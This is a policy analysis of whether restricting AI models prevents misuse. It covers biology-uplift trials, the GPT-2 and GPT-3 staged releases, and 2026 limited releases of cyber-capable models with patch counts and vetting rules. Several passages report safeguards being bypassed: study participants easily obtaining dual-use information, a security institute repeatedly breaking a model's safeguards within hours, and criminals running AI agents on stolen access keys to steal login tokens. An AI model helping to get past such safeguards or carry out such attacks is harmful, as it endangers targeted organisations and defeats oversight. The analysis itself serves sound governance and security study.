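Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. Working with the research institute RAND, they read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from one task, joining pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. People can choose the pieces and the method entirely at a computer, where AI ought to help, but the models often gave bad advice.

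Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the original result is a weak guide to what a novice could do today.

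### A much larger effect on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much clearer effect using models from the same period. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests the novices weren't using them very well.

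Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that in mid-2025, people seeking such information often had no need to look for a less restricted model.

The two trials don't contradict each other, because one measured whether people answered questions correctly and the other whether they completed laboratory work, which also takes practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it.

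People disagree about how long this need for practical skill will protect against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard. But over 90% of both groups failed to finish the core tasks after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and a real misuser would also have to obtain the equipment and materials.

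Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Someone with a year or two of training could use good advice much more easily and might gain more from it.

For hacking, the best evidence that AI's help matters comes from real cases. Anthropic describes an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters who collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic judges that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. There is no comparison group, but one person could hardly have worked that fast unaided. Criminals ran these campaigns with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones could probably have done much of the work.

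### Who actually switches

People with a definite goal and some technical skill do switch. Zhipu did, and so did the developer of the covert biology platform that Anthropic banned. Even the study of rebuilding biology tools had to use four other models after Fable 5 refused the task.

Switching to an open-weight model can still be harder than the sceptics assume. In a smaller experiment, Muthupandiyan and colleagues changed the software through which the agents used their tools. Kimi K3's score with the full ProteinMPNN paper fell from 71.9% to zero, probably because it could no longer operate the tools properly, while the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed. A misuser who switches may have to rebuild their set-up around the new model, and running a very large one requires either expensive hardware or a hosting company that might notice the misuse.

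Some criminals have made an effort to keep using a closed model. Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims, and that an attacker then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This suggests that open-weight models were not an obviously better choice, though it doesn't prove that the attacker needed Claude, because a stolen key is free and hides the thief's identity.

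Casual misusers seem the least likely to go elsewhere. After X restricted Grok's image editing, some users moved to Grok's website or app, but many apparently did not.

### Where each side is right

Developers can reply to the sceptics that a lead of some months is worth having if defenders use it. Each new release also renews the lead. If closed developers release a better model every five months and open-weight developers match each one five months later, every ability becomes available without restrictions after five months, but the newest abilities are always available only from the closed developers. Restrictions would then affect only people who need abilities less than five months old.

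Whether restrictions prevent a harm therefore depends largely on how advanced a model it requires and how determined the people behind it are.

| Harm | Equal help elsewhere? | Who is closer to right |
|---|---|---|
| Organised scams and propaganda | Yes, since older models write well enough | Sceptics |
| Casual abuse, such as fake nude images | Yes, but many people won't look for it | Developers |
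| Cyberattacks that use familiar methods | Yes, or within months | Sceptics |
| Finding flaws that only the newest models can find | No, until other models catch up | Developers, for a time |
| Misuse of a simple closed biology tool | Probably, if the training data is available | Sceptics |
| Misuse of a complex closed biology tool | Not yet, if RFdiffusion3 is a fair guide | Developers |
| Biological weapons made with a chatbot's help | Some, but nobody has measured the gap | Unsettled |

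The sceptics' case is weakest where one model is ahead of all the others, because a blocked user can't get equally good help elsewhere. This is a good reason to restrict Fable 5 more tightly on finding software flaws than on writing phishing emails, which many models can do.

The effect of restrictions is harder to judge for biological weapons. Mid-2025 models gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory, newer models probably give more, and how much models help people with some training is largely unknown. But restricting this kind of help could be worthwhile even if 90% of the people it stopped found equal help elsewhere, because it would still prevent a tenth of the harm the whole group would have caused. A reduction that small would hardly be noticeable in scam messages, but it could justify a good deal of inconvenience if it applied to the risk of a deliberate epidemic.

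## The case for releasing in stages, from GPT-2 onwards

A developer can only restrict requests that it knows are dangerous, and staged release is partly a way to learn which ones are. Its supporters argue that nobody can list a model's harmful uses before people have the model. A small release reveals some of those uses while few people can do damage, and delaying the full release gives everyone else time to prepare.

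Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, explain that people can adapt a general-purpose model to so many tasks that no single organisation can anticipate all the risks or benefits. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a technology that has become easy to misuse, and has proved profitable for misusers, is very hard to take away again. Slowing its spread early could therefore help even if determined people get it eventually.

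Some made-up figures show how a small release can limit the harm from unexpected misuse. If one user in 5,000 would misuse a model in a way its developer hadn't thought of, a release to 50,000 people would include about ten such users, which might be enough for the developer to notice the pattern. A release to 50 million would include about 10,000 of them on the first day. But the small release helps only if the developer is watching for misuse and fixes the problem before giving more people access.

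### Ways to divide a release

Since 2019, the usual first step in a staged release has shifted from releasing a smaller model to giving a small group of users access. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), for example, describes giving auditors or expert testers a model before the public gets it.

| What the developer limits at first | Example | What the early stage can miss |
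|---|---|---|
| Size | OpenAI published small versions of GPT-2 before the full model | Abilities that only the larger model has |
| Function | OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers and tried longer ones with a few customers | Misuse that needs the missing function |
| Users | Trusted colleagues get the model first, then people who apply, then the public | Misuse by people the developer would never choose |

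The developer also has to decide when to move to the next stage. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several options, including a fixed date, a review every couple of months, and waiting for an event such as another group reproducing the work. A fixed date gives defenders a deadline, but they may not be ready by then. Waiting until another group reproduces the model ends the delay once it no longer protects anyone, but it lets the least cautious competitor determine the timing. Liang and colleagues propose releasing a model to the public only after a set period for analysis, and only if it meets a safety standard.

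### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could continue with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, reports that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but that it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing.

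OpenAI therefore published only a small version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

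In its February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months but gave no plan to release the full model. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version and shared the two largest with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Size published, in parameters | What OpenAI said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
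| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Four research institutions studied the models between releases. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

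In November, by contrast, OpenAI treated the Cornell team's results as a reason to release the full model. People had rated the credibility of the 355-million model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91, and OpenAI cited the small last increase. That is sensible if the previous release did no harm, but a developer that compares each model only with the one before could end up releasing much more capable models without ever finding a reason to stop. Ovadya and Whittlestone call a similar difficulty the "slow drip problem", because gradual progress offers no obvious place to draw a line.

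Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and generated propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model, but not that any had. Teams at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the model's biases and how easily software could detect its text.

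OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Such high accuracy is needed because most text is genuine. If 100 out of 10,000 posts came from GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 95 of the fake posts and 495 of the genuine ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be genuine. With 99.9% accuracy, about 9% would be. OpenAI also found that further training of the language model made its text harder to detect.

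Other developers mostly withheld their models too. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) describes a student who reportedly reproduced GPT-2 with computing resources from Google, then withheld the result because of similar concerns. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of their text generator, Grover. Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. As of August 2019, nobody had publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2. By November, other developers had released larger ones, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release partly to give the field a full example of one.

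OpenAI's restraint therefore delayed public access to models of this size by at least six months. In that time, researchers learned a lot about fake text and how to detect it, but did not produce a detector that OpenAI considered good enough to use alone.

### What the lack of misuse shows

By the time OpenAI released the full model, it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no sign of anyone doing so. OpenAI may have overestimated the risk, the delay may have prevented misuse, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing.

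The 774-million-parameter model is some evidence that the fear was wrong. Anyone could download it from August, and people found its text almost as credible as the full model's. If propagandists had lacked only cheap, convincing text, some of them might have started using it. But they had only about three months before OpenAI's November report, and a criminal group may need longer to hear about a tool and build it into its work.

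If the delay worked, it probably worked by keeping the best version from people who would have tried it while it was in the news. It is less likely to have worked by giving defenders time to build a filter, because detectors were still too inaccurate.

Misuse could also easily have escaped notice. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it, and nobody could reliably recognise its text. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

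The GPT-2 case can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict much the same result. For example, a report of no misuse might be 90% likely if the fear was wrong, 80% if the delay worked and 85% if misuse went unnoticed. Someone who thought the three equally probable beforehand should then put them at about 35%, 31% and 33%, which is almost no change. A comparison with an immediate release would help, but OpenAI released GPT-2 only once. OpenAI also couldn't count misuse after November, because by then anyone could download the model.

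OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release, responded that none of the caution rested on that belief, and that the release was entirely consistent with OpenAI's current practice of learning from each deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

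OpenAI's 2019 posts support Brundage about the motive, since they discuss fake news, impersonation and spam and don't mention a sudden leap. They support the claim of consistency less well, because the staged plan came three months after the decision to withhold the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns against concluding that OpenAI merely looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. If the absence of harm after a cautious release always counts as proof that the caution was unnecessary, a precaution can look justified only when it fails.

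### From published files to access through servers

OpenAI took a different approach with its next major language model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it began giving selected developers and researchers access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives this approach its name and sets two requirements for it. The developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from removing those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are much easier when the model stays on the developer's servers.

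GPT-3's release was largely reversible, unlike the release of GPT-2's files, because OpenAI could close a customer's account, limit how much text the customer generated or shut down the service.

Running the model also let OpenAI watch what people did with it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, which it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common.

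One of OpenAI's early restrictions limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running influence campaigns had previously written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI then studied longer answers in a pilot and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

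GPT-3's release is much better evidence for staging than GPT-2's, because OpenAI discovered specific mistakes in its expectations and changed its safeguards as a result. OpenAI also found plenty of misuse once it could see what users were doing, which makes the lack of reported GPT-2 misuse less reassuring. Part of the difference may be that GPT-3 was more capable, so the comparison doesn't prove that people had misused GPT-2 without being noticed.

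OpenAI dropped the GPT-3 waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The timing depended on that condition rather than a set date, but OpenAI alone judged whether the condition was met.

A developer that intends to publish a model's files can still release the model in stages first. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends this as a way to observe how people are likely to misuse and modify the model. A developer that runs the early stages on its own servers would probably underestimate misuse, though, since people who want to remove the safeguards have good reason to wait for the files.

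### Objections to staging

One objection is that most new models are only slightly better than models the public already has, so releasing them in stages delays them and teaches the developer little. This is largely right, because if each improvement is small, the last public model has already served as the trial for the next one. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI's approach of learning from successive deployments works best when releases are frequent and the changes minor, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always differ so little. Staging is therefore most useful for a model that is a large advance on its predecessors, because experience with them is then a poor guide. However, the developer has to recognise a large advance before release, and may not detect it in testing.

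Another objection is that hand-picked early users won't find many problems. If one member of the public in 5,000 would misuse a model in some unexpected way, the chance that a random group of 500 contains even one such person is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^500 ≈ 9.5%

The chance should be lower still in a group that the developer has vetted, so months of good behaviour by trusted users is very weak evidence of how the public will behave. The developer can partly make up for this by asking experts to attack the model. It can also give access to people who answer a public call and whom it approves, a group that Liang and colleagues treat as a middle ring of users. These people are more varied than the developer's colleagues, and the developer still knows who they are.

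Letting in more people sooner creates the opposite problem. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. How much this matters depends on the harm. A developer can let ten spammers through and study them to improve its filter, but it can't reasonably wait for someone to start an epidemic to learn how to prevent the next one. For the gravest harms, the case for staging therefore has to rest on expert testing and on the time staging gives defenders.

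Staging also withholds models from outside researchers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a case study by Newman, who found that staged release can make independent evaluation harder and delay benefits. A doctor at Imperial College London took 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write accurate scientific abstracts, and could have done it much earlier if OpenAI had released the full model at once.

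Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models argued more broadly for release in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Large organisations that wanted to cause harm could probably build a similar model themselves, so withholding one mostly affects people with fewer resources, who might use it for spam, fake reviews or cheating on tests. The researchers thought the benefits of release outweighed those harms, partly because the few teams able to build such models could never think of every way to test them.

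This was a reasonable view of the models of 2021. It is less convincing for a model that can find serious software flaws, because releasing it could let people without the resources to build one do much more damage than a spammer. Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that even if publishing every model was acceptable then, it might not be in future.

Researchers don't always need the model's files. A developer can run a test for them, give them access through an API, or let them work with the model's internal parameters on computers it controls. Running tests for outsiders gives the developer the most control, but it is slow and doesn't suit research in which each question depends on the last answer. Researchers can study the model much more deeply on the developer's computers, but they still need the developer's permission.

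### A neutral board to choose early users

That dependence is a problem if the research might embarrass the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that outside testers may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. A developer that chooses its own early users also invites accusations of favouritism and of managing its publicity. In 2019, for instance, OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demonstration of GPT-2 while withholding the full model from the public.

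The Stanford researchers therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board", or government auditors, to decide who gets early access. The board would choose people from a range of disciplines and parts of society, and a developer couldn't drop a tester for criticising its model.

Liang and colleagues worked out a more detailed proposal in 2022 for giving researchers access:

1. The developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most urgent.
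2. A researcher submits a short proposal that explains the purpose, the access required and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review the proposal, and the board makes a recommendation.
4. The developer approves, rejects or defers the request.

The developer would still make the final decision, but the public would know if it went against the board. This might make companies more willing to take part, but it would protect critics less well than the earlier proposal. A company that expected damaging results could refuse access and accept some bad publicity to avoid much worse publicity from the researcher's findings.

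Work on auditing suggests ways to make a release board more independent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose a company's auditors, or that a central fund pay them. It cites the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and that people wait before moving between auditing jobs and jobs at AI companies. A release board would need similar rules, because the people who understand these models best often work, or hope to work, for the companies that make them.

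Speed might be harder to achieve than independence. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, as they recently have in cybersecurity, a board that takes two months to choose the early users could use up much of the time that staging is meant to give defenders. One solution is to vet people before there is a model to release. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest "release safety levels", under which an organisation that passes an audit can use any model at its approved level without applying again.

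## Whether the limited releases of 2026 helped defenders

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 gave defenders no benefit that anyone could count. Developers justified most of the limited releases of 2026 by the danger of hacking, and repairs to software flaws are easier to count. It is therefore possible to check roughly whether defenders used their head start.

### Two times to compare

Letting defenders go first reduces harm if they finish their work before attackers can exploit the same flaws. For a single flaw, let D be the time defenders need to find it, confirm it, write a repair and get users to install it. Let A be the time an attacker with an equally good tool needs to find the flaw and build a working attack. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, defenders win when D is less than A. If defenders get it H days earlier, they win when

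D < A + H

A head start changes the outcome only for flaws that take longer to fix than an attacker needs to exploit them, but less than that time plus the head start. Defenders would fix the quicker ones in time anyway, and would still be too late for the slower ones. If an attacker needs 20 days, a 13-day head start helps with flaws whose fixes take between 20 and 33 days to develop and install, while a 93-day head start helps with those that take up to 113 days.

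Defenders' head start ends when attackers get an equally capable tool from any source. If a developer restricts its model for a year but a competitor releases a similar one after three months, defenders get only those three months.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to keep such a model from helping attackers,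 and it expected other developers to reach the same level soon.

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. The 12 launch members included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

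In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

A 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

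Mozilla's figure is the most useful because it counts repairs. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, only indirect signs, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches.

Anthropic has published much more about open-source software, which it scanned itself. The figures below for reports and patches come from its public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the later figures come from Anthropic's November update (Anthropic, 2026).

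| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws Claude had found, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%). The delay was in patching. Between the two dates, reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and patched ones by about three, so the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three patches a day, clearing it would take about four years even if Claude found nothing more.

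That assessment is too pessimistic in some respects. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so some will be wrong and need no repair. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes. But a patch on the dashboard means only that maintainers have released a repair, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. Nobody has published the most important figure, the number of vulnerable machines that became safe.

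The main shortage is of people to fix the flaws. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and Anthropic reports that some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. By contrast, companies using its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade an overworked volunteer to make the repairs. Having staff to fix flaws seems to have mattered at least as much as having the best model to find them.

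Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced additional funding of $35 million in credits in August, partly for groups that patch open-source software. The credits pay for use of the model, but a maintainer still has to read and approve its work.

### Doubts about Anthropic's figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

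Anthropic does have a reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. It normally waits 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing them. Until then, it publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint for each flaw, which outsiders can later check against the full description.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, examined the ledger about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reported finding 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings, and only one was a real security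 flaw.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer decides not to fix it, which makes its accuracy look better than it would to a busy maintainer. Some of the disagreement also came from error, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November because many reported flaws were duplicates. The number of serious flaws is therefore probably much smaller than the headlines suggested, though Mozilla's 271 repairs do not depend on Claude's ratings.

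### When attackers could get an equal tool

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was already competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 93 days after Glasswing began.

Sol had safeguards, so its release didn't immediately give every criminal an equally capable tool. But the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly got past those safeguards, often within hours. Defenders' head start over attackers with similar skill may have lasted only about three months. Their head start over attackers who had to wait for an open-weight model would end between August and November, based on the usual gap of four to seven months.

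The open-source repairs were far from finished by either date. Anthropic knew of 97 patches in late May and 421 in late August, so the number on 9 July was between the two.

Some attackers had useful tools before defenders' head start ended. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that in May 2026 Google documented an attack, developed with AI's help, on a previously unknown flaw. The article also suggests that restricted models may not always be far ahead. In a test on Chrome's V8 software, Google's restricted Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed problems and the standard version found 47. However, both the standard version and Claude Opus 4.6 missed ten of the problems, and one flaw can be enough for an attacker.

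Records of real attacks don't yet show a disaster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of the year. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication stayed at about 200, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

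VulnCheck also traced 126 published flaws to Glasswing and found that attackers had used one, in the publishing software Ghost. This is weak evidence that early repair worked, because only about 1.4% of all flaws became known targets in that period. A random group of 126 would include 1.8 known targets on average, and one or none about 47% of the time.

### Sol, Argon and the 5.2 models

The later limited releases were shorter and had different purposes.

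| Model | Stated reason for the limit | Who got access | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | No safeguards strong enough for the public | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | About nine weeks | Anthropic released Fable 5, a similar model with new classifiers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A request from the US government | About 20 partners | 13 days | The government approved a wider release |
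| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Safety concerns | Selected users | 13 days | Google opened it to developers and subscribers |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Its hacking and biology skills, without the public version's safeguards | Approved security and biomedical organisations | No end date | Still in force, while the public uses Fable 5.2 |

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either. Fable 5 came out about a week later. The limited stage for this class of model therefore ended when Anthropic judged its classifiers ready, before most of the open-source repairs were done.

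The Sol preview mainly gave the government and OpenAI time to test the model. The Next Web (2026) reports that the US government approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name, under arrangements that went beyond the voluntary reviews in President Trump's June executive order. Fortune reports that OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks. According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated the model, and federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

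OpenAI objected to the arrangement in its announcement, arguing that such limits keep the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. Only the 20 partners could have gained a head start on attackers. If a limit keeps out both a hospital's security team and the people attacking it, the hospital gains no head start.

Google's limited release was similar in length, but its purpose is less clear. On 30 September, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company would withhold Argon from the public for now. The same day, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model for Google in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describing it as a tool for cyber defence, among other uses, and saying it would roll out soon. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that ordinary subscribers had it by 13 October.

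A thirteen-day preview is too short for most repairs. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, not counting the time it takes to install the patch. Short previews can still be useful for testing safeguards or for fixing flaws in a service that one company runs and can patch the same day. There seems to be no public count of the flaws that early users of Sol or Argon repaired.

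Anthropic took another approach with its 5.2 models. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), describes them as the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5.2, with its safeguards, on the same day that vetted organisations could start applying for Mythos 5.2, so defenders never had the model to themselves. Defenders with access to Mythos can do work that Fable blocks, but this advantage lasts only until attackers find a good jailbreak for Fable or another company's model catches up.

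### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 defenders had to race attackers in public to secure software. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

Word of the flaws leaked early, so attackers could start looking for them before the patches were out. Once the patches were released, thousands of organisations still had to install them. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher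 had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

AI had shortened the search for flaws and the maintainers had written the repair, so installation was now the slow part. Limiting access to a website delays attackers, who can't use a flaw on a server they can't reach, but it doesn't shorten the time defenders need to fix the flaw. An organisation that can limit access quickly needs less of a head start.

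The case also shows a danger in finding flaws faster than people can fix them. Glasswing has produced thousands of reports of unpatched flaws, each valuable to a thief. If someone leaked a batch, attackers would not need a model as good as Mythos to find those flaws.

### Which releases gave defenders enough time

The limited release of Mythos Preview probably gave enough time to partners who could fix their own software and deliver updates quickly. Mozilla is the best example, having fixed the 271 flaws in Firefox by 22 May, before any comparable model was public. Other large partners may have done equally well, but without their repair counts, outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws they fixed in time.

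For open-source software, the head start was mostly too short for the number of flaws Mythos Preview found. Even if all 421 patches known in late August had reached users, far more flaws would have remained open. Defenders were still better off than if everyone had received the model in April, because attackers could then have used it to find the same flaws before they were patched.

The Sol and Argon stages were probably too short to make much difference to defenders, and the 5.2 release wasn't meant to give them extra time. Judging any of these cases properly requires knowing how many machines had the patches on the day an equally capable tool became available, and how many of the remaining flaws attackers then found. The second number is hard to collect because attackers don't report what they find.

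Security specialists disagree about how serious the wider problem is. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that attackers equipped with AI are likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term. VulnCheck thinks better models currently help defenders more than attackers. Both could be right if large software companies gain from the models while the many organisations that install patches late do not.

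### How trusted-access programmes vet people

A longer head start requires keeping attackers out while letting many defenders in. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes Google's programme as a head start for high-priority defenders. The programme serves governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, among others. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is broader, and Neowin reports that it opened a security-focused model to thousands of developers.

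Anthropic publishes the most detailed rules. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, introduced in October, which include Mythos 5.2. Glasswing members moved into the top tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
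| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details. Applicants describe their work to establish its purpose, and those who want to write exploits must provide more evidence. A company's own testing team, for example, must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, and must show professional certifications, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

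Approval normally covers work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, and its clients may not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. It forbids some activities, such as extortion, in every tier.

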